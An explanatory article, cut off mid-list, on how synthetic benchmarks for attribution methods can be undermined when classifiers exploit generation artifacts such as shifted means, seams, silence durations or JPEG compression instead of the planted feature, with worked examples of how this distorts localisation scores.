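# Shortcut learning in synthetic benchmarks: when classifiers use generation artifacts instead of the planted feature

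## Planted features and the assumption that a classifier uses them

An attribution method scores each part of a classifier's input by its contribution to the output. The parts may be pixels of an image, time steps of a heart recording or nodes of a graph. To test whether the scores are reliable, researchers often build a synthetic benchmark. They generate artificial examples, plant a class-revealing pattern at a chosen location, train a classifier on the examples, and check whether the attribution method gives high scores to that location.

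The test depends on the classifier using the planted pattern, and sometimes it doesn't. If the program that generates the data also makes one class slightly noisier or brighter than the other, a classifier can tell the classes apart by that difference and ignore the pattern. Its accuracy stays high, but the benchmark's recorded answer is wrong for this classifier, so an attribution method that describes it correctly can score poorly. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

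### Why real data seldom show what a model used

A labelled X-ray includes a diagnosis but doesn't show which pixels a particular network will use to reach it. An expert can't identify those pixels either, because they depend on the network. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of a tumour dataset in which every positive scan has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on it will learn the cross. A map that highlights the cross is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the model used, but a person judging the map will mark it down for missing the tumour.

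Outlines drawn around objects have the same weakness. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point to image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and label an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep. Such classifiers depend a good deal on pixels outside the outline.

Another common approach is to alter the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the prediction collapses. But it may collapse only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, looked for an empirical test that could distinguish a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model and from the side effects of altering the data. Every test they could think of failed, so they turned to axioms instead. The problem remains in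 more recent work. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that removing a feature from natural data usually means replacing it with an estimated value, which can itself mislead the model.

The designer of a synthetic dataset decides in advance which parts of the input will reveal the class, and writes the decision down.

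### The additive recipe

For time series a common recipe is a simple sum. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, write each series as

x = n + f

where n is a background and f holds the planted feature, the class-revealing pattern that the designer intends the classifier to use. The feature occupies a window of L consecutive steps, and f is zero everywhere else. Their background is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Their features are level shifts, bell-shaped pulses, sine waves and rising trends, and the two classes differ either in the height of the feature (amplitude 1 against 2) or in its length (30 steps against 60, in a series of 150). The generator places the window at random in each series, so that position does not give the class away. It also stores a ground-truth mask: a row of zeros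 and ones, with a one at each step that the feature occupies.

Here is a series of ten steps, made up for illustration, with a level shift of height 2 at steps 4 to 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background n | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Feature f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
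| Series x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier trains on rows like x and their class labels. The mask stays out of sight until someone scores an attribution against it.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a Python package of the same name that does this bookkeeping. The package generates backgrounds of plain noise, random walks or seasonal signals, adds features to one or more channels, records the masks and computes the scores. According to Baer, researchers previously wrote a new generator from scratch for each study.

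### The attribution methods

S(x) is the score that a network gives to a particular class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the gradient method to image classifiers. This method rates each input x_i by the derivative ∂S/∂x_i, which is how fast the class score would change if x_i changed a little.

Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by x_i, so it measures the input's contribution to the output rather than the output's sensitivity to the input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a model that predicts future capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the amounts. With 1,000 in the first investment and 50 in the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 500, which reverses the ranking.

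Sundararajan and colleagues derived the integrated gradients method from their axioms. It requires a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by x_i − x′_i. The attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′). Their motivating example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat at x = 2. The gradient there is zero, so the gradient method assigns x an attribution of 0, while integrated gradients assigns it 1.

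Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the class score drops. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across an image. The version in Ancona and colleagues' comparison sets one input at a time to zero and computes S(x) − S(x with x_i = 0). On a purely linear model with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and this form of occlusion all equal the weight times the input.

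Class activation maps are computed from a network's internal feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used convolutional networks that end by pooling each feature map over all positions and taking a weighted sum for each class. Without the pooling step, the same weighted sum gives one value per position: M(t) = Σ_k w_k·f_k(t), where f_k is the k-th feature map and w_k its weight for the class. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) applied the technique to time series in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, and *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) gives the formula for that setting, with one value per time step.

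### Scoring an attribution against the mask

A localisation score measures how well high attributions coincide with the mask. Baer and colleagues treat the matter as a search problem. Pick a threshold and select every step whose attribution reaches it. Precision is the share of selected steps that lie in the mask, and recall is the share of the mask's steps among those selected. Lowering the threshold traces out a curve of precision against recall, and AUC-PR is the area under that curve. A random ranking achieves a precision of about the prevalence, the fraction of steps that the mask covers, so a longer window raises the area without any merit on the method's part. The correction is

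AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

which puts chance at roughly 0 and a perfect ranking at 1.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step inside the mask has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen step outside it, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. Relevance mass accuracy, which Arras and colleagues introduced, is the sum of the attributions inside the mask divided by the sum of all attributions.

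Suppose a method returns the attributions 1, 0, 2, 9, 4, 7, 5, 1, 0, 1 for the ten-step series above. Steps 4 and 6 rank highest and both lie in the mask, so precision is 1 up to a recall of two thirds. Step 7, outside the mask, ranks third. Step 5, the last masked step, ranks fourth, which brings recall to 1 and precision to three quarters. The code on xaitimesynth's *Metrics* page starts the curve at precision 1, keeps the highest precision at each level of recall and joins the points with straight lines. The area is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 + (1/3)·(1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.958. With a prevalence of 0.3, AUC-PR′ is (0.958 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.94. Only one of the 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a masked and an unmasked step is in the wrong order (step 5 against step 7), so AUROC is 20/21 = 0.95. Relevance mass accuracy is lower, at 20/30 = 0.67, because it depends on the size of the attributions and not just their order,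 and a third of the total lies outside the mask.

In xaitimesynth's *Package Overview*, random attributions on series with a 30% window score 0.302 on relevance mass accuracy and 0.504 on AUROC, both about what chance would give, but 0.072 on AUC-PR′, where chance should be 0. At least part of that excess comes from starting every curve at precision 1. Ties can raise the score further. A completely flat attribution locates nothing, but under this code its AUC-PR is (1 + prevalence)/2, which makes its AUC-PR′ exactly 0.5. Its AUROC is also 0.5, which is chance for that metric. If attributions are signed, positive and negative values can cancel in the denominator of relevance mass accuracy. Arras and colleagues convert their maps to positive values before computing it.

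### The argument from accuracy

All of these scores compare an attribution with the mask, and the mask records what the designer did. Whether an attribution is faithful depends on what the model did. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate the two notions of ground truth explicitly, one belonging to the process that generated the data and the other to the behaviour of the model. To get from the first to the second, benchmark designers rely on a short argument:

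1. The planted feature is the only thing in the data that reveals the class.
2. The classifier predicts the class accurately on examples it has not seen.
3. Therefore the classifier uses the planted feature.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this procedure the "Controlled Synthetic Data Check". The check can be used only if one can reasonably assume that the model has learned the intended reasoning, and the review recommends reporting the model's accuracy to support that assumption. Baer similarly writes that if the simulated feature is the only information that distinguishes the classes and the model is highly accurate, "it likely relies on that feature".

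This reasoning is valid if only the planted feature varies with the class, because a classifier cannot beat chance on fresh data unless its output varies with something that does. The classifier must then be using the planted feature, or at least some aspect of it. A generation artifact, a difference between classes that the data generator introduces without the designer intending it, makes that condition false without lowering accuracy. If the background noise happens to have a larger variance in one class, for example, a classifier that measures only variance might reach 99% accuracy. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the classifier found some difference between the classes, but not that the planted feature was the only one.

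Baer explicitly warns that a classifier may not use the planted feature if the generator creates "systematic differences in signal statistics between classes" and the model learns those as a shortcut. Baer presents this as a risk for designers to consider and still supports synthetic evaluation.

Other criticisms of the argument do not depend on artifacts. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the general objection that a known correlation between features and labels does not guarantee that a network will use those features. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a case in which importance scores derived from a data generator give a feature no weight for one cluster of points, although the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates the points by that feature. It is therefore disputed whether a mask should be called ground truth at all.

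Domeniconi and colleagues make this argument about their May 2026 benchmark. They placed six kinds of geometric figure (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with random colour, rotation, size and position. The backgrounds for every class came from the same distribution, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. They take their networks' test accuracy of about 99% as a sign that classification is "driven by foreground shape and not background artifacts".

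The 99% score is not enough to support that conclusion by itself, since networks that exploited a difference in backgrounds could also have scored 99%. The shared background distribution does support it, but doesn't show whether the networks used the figure's outline, its corners or the amount of coloured area. This matters because Domeniconi and colleagues use similarity to the masks as the measure of a map's true quality when they rank other evaluation metrics.

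### Shortcuts, and three ways for the mask to be wrong

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term shortcut learning its current meaning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder testing conditions. The usual test set comes from the same distribution as the training set, so a shortcut passes it as easily as the intended rule does. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the two rules. The designers of a synthetic benchmark may never generate such data, so a shortcut can go unnoticed indefinitely. It is therefore more useful here to call a rule a shortcut whenever it works on the benchmark without using the intended feature, whether or not anyone has seen it fail.

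In their toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules solve the task, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or the object's location, which happened to correlate with the class. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. An attribution for that network could highlight the star even though the network ignored its shape, so agreement with a mask of the object does not rule out a shortcut.

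It helps to distinguish three situations in attribution benchmarks. In the simplest, there is class information outside the mask, such as the noisier background, or the cross on the X-ray if the mask covers the tumour. The claim that the planted feature is the only class information is then false, and a faithful attribution will put weight where the mask has zeros.

Even when all the class information comes from the planted feature, a classifier may not look for the feature's pattern in its window, because a crude summary of the series can be enough to separate the classes. In the level-shift data of Baer and colleagues, the shift lasts 60 of 150 steps and has height 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Before any standardisation, the mean of a whole series is therefore about 0.4 in one class and 0.8 in the other, and the noise moves it by only about 0.08. A rule that compares the mean with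 0.6 would be right about 99% of the time without locating any window. The gradient of a mean is the same at every step, so a faithful gradient map for this rule is flat. Baer and colleagues standardised their series before training, which removes this particular difference if it is done series by series.

Finally, a classifier may need only part of the feature. To detect a level shift, a network can use the jump at the edge and ignore the plateau. Baer and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiments. On the dataset where level shifts differed in length, both of their networks classified every test series correctly, yet integrated gradients scored an AUC-PR′ of −0.10 for the class with longer shifts, which is worse than chance. They suggest that attributions gathered at the change points, and they concede that a model may legitimately rely on such points. Their result does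 not prove this, since a network could also separate the classes by a summary that tracks how many steps are raised. If a classifier relied only on step 4 of the ten-step series, a faithful attribution would be zero everywhere else. Its relevance mass accuracy would be a perfect 1, but its AUROC would be only 0.67 because the mask also includes steps 5 and 6.

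## How a data generator makes classes differ by accident

A classifier that uses only the edge of a level shift still relies on something the designer planted, but generators also create unintended differences between classes. These differences come from ordinary decisions about the feature's strength, extent and position, how it is combined with the background, what the other class contains, and which processing steps follow. Each decision can produce a class-wise statistic, which is a summary number, such as the mean or variance, whose distribution differs between the classes.

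### Strength and extent

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced a generator that later work has reused. Each example has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. The background comes from one of seven random processes, the simplest being Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator marks a block of cells as informative, then adds a constant μ (1 by default) to each of them in the positive class and subtracts μ in the negative class.

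In the normal-sized version, the block covers more than 35% of the cells. On Gaussian noise, the mean of a whole example is then around 0.35 or more in one class and −0.35 or less in the other, while the noise gives that mean a standard deviation of only 1/√2500 = 0.02. A rule that checks the sign of the mean is almost never wrong, and it works without locating the block. In some variants the block moves from example to example, which doesn't change the mean. In the rarest variants, fewer than 5% of the cells are informative. At 4%, the class means are ±0.04, two standard deviations from zero, so the sign rule is still right about 98% of the time.

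The background also affects how well the mean predicts the class. In one of the autoregressive versions, each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus new noise, so a channel can stay high or low for a long stretch, and its overall mean fluctuates by about 0.18. The sign rule is then right about 97% of the time when the block covers 35% of the series, but only about 71% of the time when it covers 10%. The same planted constant therefore reveals the class through the mean much more reliably in some datasets of the collection than in others.

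A classifier can also be accurate using only a small part of the block. With Gaussian noise, a single informative cell has the right sign 84% of the time, and the average of ten such cells has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The normal-sized block contains more than 875 informative cells. A faithful attribution for an accurate classifier could put all its weight on ten cells or spread it evenly over all 2,500, and neither would match the mask.

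Ismail and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that a model need not use every informative cell, so they also replace the top-ranked cells with fresh background and measure how far accuracy falls. They report results for models with an accuracy above 95%, which a model using only the mean could reach. They also found that network architecture affected precision and recall more than anything else did, with no clear difference between attribution methods. This is what we would expect if different architectures used different cells, but it would also happen if the attribution methods worked worse on some architectures.

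Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) used the same recipe in *XTSC-Bench* for 60 single-channel and 60 multi-channel datasets of 50 time steps. They evaluated attribution methods only on classifiers with an accuracy above 90%, since a poor classifier may not have learned the features. This is a sensible precaution against undertrained networks, but it doesn't exclude shortcuts. With one channel of Gaussian noise and a window of 15 steps, the mean of a series is about 0.3 or −0.3, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The sign of the mean therefore gives the right class about 98% of the time, which is enough to pass the 90% threshold.

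A level shift of height h over L of a series' T steps moves the series mean by h·L/T, so doubling the length changes the mean as much as doubling the height. A feature that averages to zero leaves the mean unchanged but can change the variance. For example, a sine wave of amplitude A over whole cycles adds (L/T)·A²/2 to the mean of the squared values. If two classes have sine waves of amplitude 1 and 2 over 60 of 150 steps, added to noise with variance 1, their mean squares are 1.2 and 1.8, and a threshold between these values classifies about 97% of the series correctly. Standardising each series removes differences in mean and variance, but it can spread class information to steps without the feature.

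### Position

In the dataset that Ismail and colleagues call Middle Box, the informative cells occupy the same block in every example of both classes, so the block's position doesn't reveal the class. But a network can learn one fixed weight for each cell, so it never has to recognise the feature in other positions.

If each class has its own window, the window's location reveals the class. Ismail and colleagues do this deliberately in their positional datasets, where the class depends on the location of the informative cells and not on their value. Even then, the mask may include cells the network doesn't need. With two possible windows, a network can infer the class by checking whether the values in one of them have changed, without using the other.

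Networks readily learn to use location when it predicts the class. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) painted a dot on each training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the dot's location encode the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images was 41.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 75.1% for the same architecture trained without dots. When the dot's colour encoded the class instead, accuracy was 28.5%. Both networks trained with dots scored well above the 10% expected from guessing, so they had also learned something about the photographed objects. A faithful attribution on a dotted image might therefore have to divide its weight between the dot and the object.

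A designer who always centres one kind of object and places another at random creates, by accident, the same kind of cue as the deliberately placed dot. The star and moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues had this flaw.

### Insertion into the background

The additive recipe keeps the background underneath the feature, but other generators replace a stretch of it. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, did this in LowVar, one of the datasets they used to test their attribution method, TimeX. Each series has 200 steps on two sensors. The background is NARMA (nonlinear autoregressive moving average) noise, in which each value depends on earlier ones. In a randomly placed window on one sensor, low-variance Gaussian noise replaces the background. Each combination of sensor (0 or 1) and mean of the inserted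 noise (−1.5 or 1.5) is a separate class.

Queen and colleagues say that their synthetic tasks follow standard practice for avoiding shortcut learning. They consider LowVar especially demanding because the window doesn't stand out from the rest of the series, so that a simple change-point detector could not find it. The construction nevertheless offers a model several things to read besides low variance:

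- **The average of each sensor.** On a given sensor, the inserted means of the two classes differ by 3. If the window were 20 steps long, the average of the whole sensor would differ by 0.3. How useful this is depends on how much the average of the NARMA background fluctuates.
- **The correlation between neighbouring values.** Background values depend on their predecessors, and independent Gaussian draws do not. A filter that responds to this change can tell which sensor holds the window.
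- **The seams.** The series jumps at both ends of the window, from wherever the background happened to be to a value near −1.5 or 1.5. The sensor on which the jump occurs, together with its usual direction, gives the class.

A network that relied on the seams would concentrate its attributions at the ends of the window and just outside it, while one that relied on a sensor's average would spread them along the whole sensor. The mask marks the window's interior in either case. The dataset's construction doesn't determine which of these a trained network uses, and a network might well combine them. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) still uses LowVar as one of its test datasets.

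All four LowVar classes contain a window, so the presence of a seam doesn't distinguish them. If one class had no window, the absence of a seam would distinguish it from the other three.

### The class with nothing planted

Suppose that class A contains a square pulse and class B a triangular one, and that the designer records a mask for each. An accurate classifier needs to detect only one of them. Its two class scores could be

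S_A(x) = b and S_B(x) = d(x)

where b is a constant and d(x) is a detector whose output exceeds b only when it finds a triangle. The classifier outputs A by default. On a series with a square, the gradient of S_A is zero at every step, and covering the square changes nothing as long as the detector still finds no triangle. An attribution that ignores the square is then faithful, but the mask for class A counts it as a failure.

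Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer described this problem for graph neural networks, which classify graphs or their nodes, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls that they found in synthetic graph benchmarks:

- **Bias term.** The network outputs one class by default and looks only for evidence of the other, as in the example above.
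- **Redundant evidence.** Part of the planted motif is enough for a correct prediction, so nobody should expect an attribution method to recover the whole.
- **Trivial explanation.** A procedure that never consults the model, such as picking a node's nearest neighbours or ranking nodes by personalised PageRank, finds the motif anyway. A method can then score well while doing something equally trivial.
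- **Poor performance or alignment.** The network has not learned the task properly, or its architecture forces it to process parts of the graph outside the motif.

Most of these pitfalls make an attribution method look worse than it is, but a trivial explanation makes it look better. The latter has been a concern in practice. Chaszczewicz cites a 2022 comparison by Amara and colleagues in which simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat more sophisticated explanation methods on the early synthetic graph datasets. To avoid the pitfalls, Faber and colleagues proposed three datasets, named infection, community and saturation. No method they tested did well on all three. Planting a motif in a graph can also change its average degree, the mean number of edges per node, which gives a classifier another cue.

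Some designers make the default explicit by planting nothing in one class. In the SeqComb datasets of Queen and colleagues, which plant rising and falling trends, class 0 contains no trend, so it has no mask that could be wrong. But every side effect of planting, such as a seam, a shifted mean or extra variance, then separates the empty class from the others.

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) presents a method for finding concepts, the recurring patterns that a convolutional network has learned to distinguish, and locating them in the input. One family of its test datasets consists of 400-step series with a square, a triangle or a half-ellipse, each 40 steps long, on a slowly varying background. Some variants require the network to distinguish one shape from another, while others require it to distinguish one shape, or either of two shapes, from background alone. Holzapfel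 and colleagues argue that a network can learn the absence of a square as readily as its presence, so they treat absence as a concept in its own right and give it a mask that covers every region where the shape is missing.

This credits a method that correctly reports a default rule, but it also makes the test very lenient. The absence mask covers 360 of the 400 steps in a series that contains the shape, and all 400 in a series without it. Holzapfel and colleagues measure overlap with relevance mass accuracy. A completely flat map would score 0.9 on this measure in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so agreement with an absence mask is weak evidence that a method has found anything.

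They were more cautious with another of their dataset families, which plants peaks in particular frequency bands, and restricted it to a single channel. They expected that if the bands were present in some channels and absent in others, a network would learn local shapes in the leftover low-frequency signal instead of the bands. They write that synthetic benchmarks are informative only if the construction of the data makes the model's behaviour predictable, "a property that is already strained on simpler datasets".

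### The production chain

Artifacts can also arise after the designer has fully specified the feature, because examples of different classes are processed with different tools. The best-documented cases come from datasets for detecting synthetic speech and images. These have no planted feature and no mask, but they show how much a production step that nobody considered part of the task can improve a network's accuracy.

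ASVspoof 2019 is a standard dataset for telling genuine speech from speech that a computer has synthesised or converted. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine recordings tend to have much longer silences at the beginning and end. Text-to-speech systems usually produce none, since their developers trim silence from the training data. Müller and colleagues gave a small network a single number for each recording, the duration of its leading silence. Its equal error rate on the evaluation data was 15.1%. (The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the system accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, and guessing gives 50%.)

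They then trained full-sized models with and without the silence. The table gives equal error rates on the evaluation data, in percent.

| Model | With silence | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9 | 27.2 |
| CNN with recurrent layers | 7.5 | 26.3 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 27.3 |
| RawNet2 | 3.6 | 15.5 |

Without the silence, all four models did worse than the network given only its duration, although RawNet2 was behind by just 0.4 points. In a separate test, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on the original recordings and trimmed only the evaluation data, and the error rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. They also gave the models the duration as an extra input, which brought no improvement. They infer that the models could already extract it from the audio.

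However, trimming silence also removes the faint background and microphone noise in real recordings. Müller and colleagues point out that a speech synthesiser may fail to imitate this noise, and that a detector can legitimately use it. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) supports separating the duration of silence from its content. It found that the proportion of silence matters for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence matters for detecting converted voices. The increases in the table therefore reflect the loss of both an artifact and real evidence. The result for duration alone avoids this problem and is enough to show that the artifact exists.

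In collections of generated images, the accidental difference between classes is the file format. GenImage, a large collection for training detectors, takes its natural photographs from ImageNet, where they are JPEG files, and stores its generated pictures as PNG files. JPEG compression discards information and leaves visible traces, whereas PNG compression is lossless. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six datasets with essentially this division.

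Researchers tested whether detectors exploit JPEG compression by first compressing the generated test images. The detectors began to classify many of these as natural. Compression might have destroyed the traces left by the image generator, so the researchers ran a second test on natural photographs that had never been JPEG-compressed, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on the Midjourney part of GenImage recognised 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs as natural, 94.84% after light compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. The detector evidently treated compression as a sign of a real photograph.

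Image size also indicated the class. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while the natural photographs vary in size and are often around 450 pixels across. The detector shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, and Grommelt and colleagues suggest that it could detect traces of how much each image was resized. In their tests, detectors made more mistakes on natural photographs that were close in size to the generated images in their training data. Removing both differences raised accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

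Later work accounts for this problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed datasets, and *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a version of GenImage in which the fakes have a JPEG quality close to that of the real images. An attribution benchmark can easily have the same problem if its designer renders one class with a new script and takes the other from an archive, or resizes only the images that received a pasted object.

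### Why a network takes the artifact when the feature is also there

An artifact makes a shortcut possible, but the planted feature is still in the data and often predicts the class at least as well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains which of the two a network uses by their predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the class, and their availability, which is how easily the network can extract a feature from the input.

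They built a generator that varies the two separately. Each example has a class y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature, the one that a model ought to use. The pair comes from a normal distribution with means y·μ_s and y·μ_c, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 in the experiments. The predictivity ρ of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the class. A mean of 1.28, for example, gives a predictivity of 0.9. The network doesn't see the two numbers. It receives a vector of 100 values,

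x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c set the availability. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without adding any information about the class, since a classifier could simply divide by α_s. A second way to change availability is to bury a feature under layers of nonlinear transformations.

Some use of z_s is justified, because it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as

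bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

To measure reliance, they go through an even grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and record the model's decisions. If p_s is the share of decisions that match the sign of z_s, and p_c the share that match the sign of z_c, then reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1, is

|2p_s − 1| − |2p_c − 1|

When the shortcut z_s has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature z_c has a predictivity of 0.9, the optimal classifier weights z_c about two and a half times as heavily as z_s. On the grid, its decisions match the sign of z_c about 91.8% of the time and the sign of z_s about 58.2% of the time, so its reliance is 0.164 − 0.836 = −0.67. A network whose decisions matched the signs of both features equally often would still have a shortcut bias of 0.67, because its reliance of 0 is 0.67 higher than the optimal classifier's.

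When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on this shortcut even when it was less predictive. Linear networks showed relatively little of this bias. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. Hermann and colleagues also prove that the bias is absent in linear networks and present in networks with ReLU units, using an approximation that treats a very wide two-layer network as a kernel method. The proof relies on further simplifications, including a small variance within classes.

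The most important result for benchmark designers is that a network can rely more on a larger feature than on a more predictive one. In a version with images, z_s set the colour of a circle and z_c the colour of a square. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle when it covered more pixels, and with a fourfold advantage in availability it did so even when the circle was less predictive. Many generation artifacts affect the whole input, as a noisier background does in a time series and compression does in an image, while the planted feature typically occupies a small window whose position varies between examples. Hermann and colleagues did not test artifacts of this kind, and a difference in variance is harder to extract than a difference in mean, because no weighted sum of the inputs measures it. Still, their results suggest that a network will often learn such an artifact first.

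Shortcut bias doesn't measure every problem with a mask. If an artifact predicts the class better than the planted feature does, the optimal classifier also relies on the artifact. A network that does the same has a shortcut bias of zero, yet its faithful attributions will fall outside the mask. Removing networks' preference for available features would not fix such a benchmark.

More recent evidence from time series is indirect. On the dataset of squares and triangles, Holzapfel and colleagues found that CENDRe gave the most weight to the corners of the square, where the signal differs most recognisably from the background. They suggest that the networks used only part of the planted shape, a pattern they describe as shortcut learning. This fits an explanation based on availability. However, they inferred the shortcut partly from the output of CENDRe, the method they were evaluating, and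 a method that exaggerates corners would have given the same result.

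## What an artifact does to the scores of attribution methods

The highlighted corners in Holzapfel and colleagues' experiment could mean that the network uses the corners or that the attribution method describes the network incorrectly. Every comparison with a ground-truth mask involves the same two unknowns, whether the classifier uses the planted feature or a generation artifact, and whether the attribution describes the classifier correctly.

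| | Faithful attribution | Unfaithful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the planted feature | High score | Usually a low score |
| Classifier uses an artifact outside the mask | Low score | Low score, or a high one if the method marks the planted feature anyway |

A low localisation score can mean that the attribution method failed or that it correctly revealed a shortcut. A high score can mean that the method correctly described a classifier that uses the planted feature, or that it marked the feature even though the classifier ignored it.

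These confusions can reverse a ranking of methods. For example, a faithful method might have an AUROC of 0.95 on classifiers that use the feature and 0.5 on classifiers that use an artifact. If 30% of the classifiers in a study use the artifact, the method's average AUROC is 0.82. A method that marks the planted window regardless of what the classifier uses could average 0.9 and rank higher.

### One classifier, two scores

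A small example shows how far apart two correct attributions can be. Each series has 150 steps of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and in one class a window of 30 steps is raised by 2. The mean of a whole series is then about 0.4 in that class and 0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Take a linear classifier with the score

S(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅₀)/150 − 0.2

that chooses the raised class whenever S is positive. It is right about 99% of the time, wherever the window lies.

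The gradient of S is 1/150 at every step, so every comparison between a step inside the window and a step outside it is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. Gradient times input gives step t the value x_t/150. Values of x_t come from a normal distribution with mean 2 inside the window and mean 0 outside it. The difference between an inside value and an outside value has mean 2 and variance 2, so the inside step ranks higher with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same values as gradient times input, as they do for any linear model.

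Both attributions describe the classifier exactly, one by giving its sensitivity to each step and the other by giving each step's contribution. A benchmark would score integrated gradients far higher, though it is no more faithful to the classifier. Because all the weights are equal, multiplying them by the input gives a rescaled copy of the series. The raw series would also have an AUROC of 0.92 if submitted as an attribution, even though it uses no information about the classifier.

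The score for gradient times input therefore depends on how much the window stands out. It is 0.76 if the window is raised by 1 and 0.98 if it is raised by 3, although the gradient stays the same. Taking absolute values lowers the earlier score of 0.92 to 0.86, because strongly negative noise then ranks high. If the baseline is also changed from 0 to 1, the AUROC falls to 0.5, because steps inside and outside the window are equally far from the baseline on average.

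In this example, the raised window is at least the reason the class means differ. Now suppose that both classes contain the same window, raised by 2, and that the generator accidentally adds 0.3 to every step in class A. The window no longer distinguishes the classes, but a classifier that thresholds the mean halfway between the two classes is still right about 97% of the time because of the artifact. On a series from class A, gradient times input again has an AUROC of 0.92, since values in the window still exceed the others by 2 on average. (For class B, whose score falls as the mean rises, the AUROC is 0.08.) The attribution is arithmetically correct, because each step in the window contributes more to the mean than a typical step elsewhere. But it would be wrong to conclude from the match that the classifier recognises the window.

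### Average degree in graph benchmarks

Trained networks on widely used graph datasets show a similar ambiguity. In 2024 Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, examined four synthetic datasets. Their graphs start from a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph that grows node by node, with new nodes tending to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The designer then links one or more motifs to it:

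- **BA2Motif:** a five-node house in class 1 and a five-node cycle in class 0.
- **BA2grid:** a 3 × 3 grid in class 1 and nothing in class 0.
- **GridHouse:** both a grid and a house in class 1, and only one of them in class 0.
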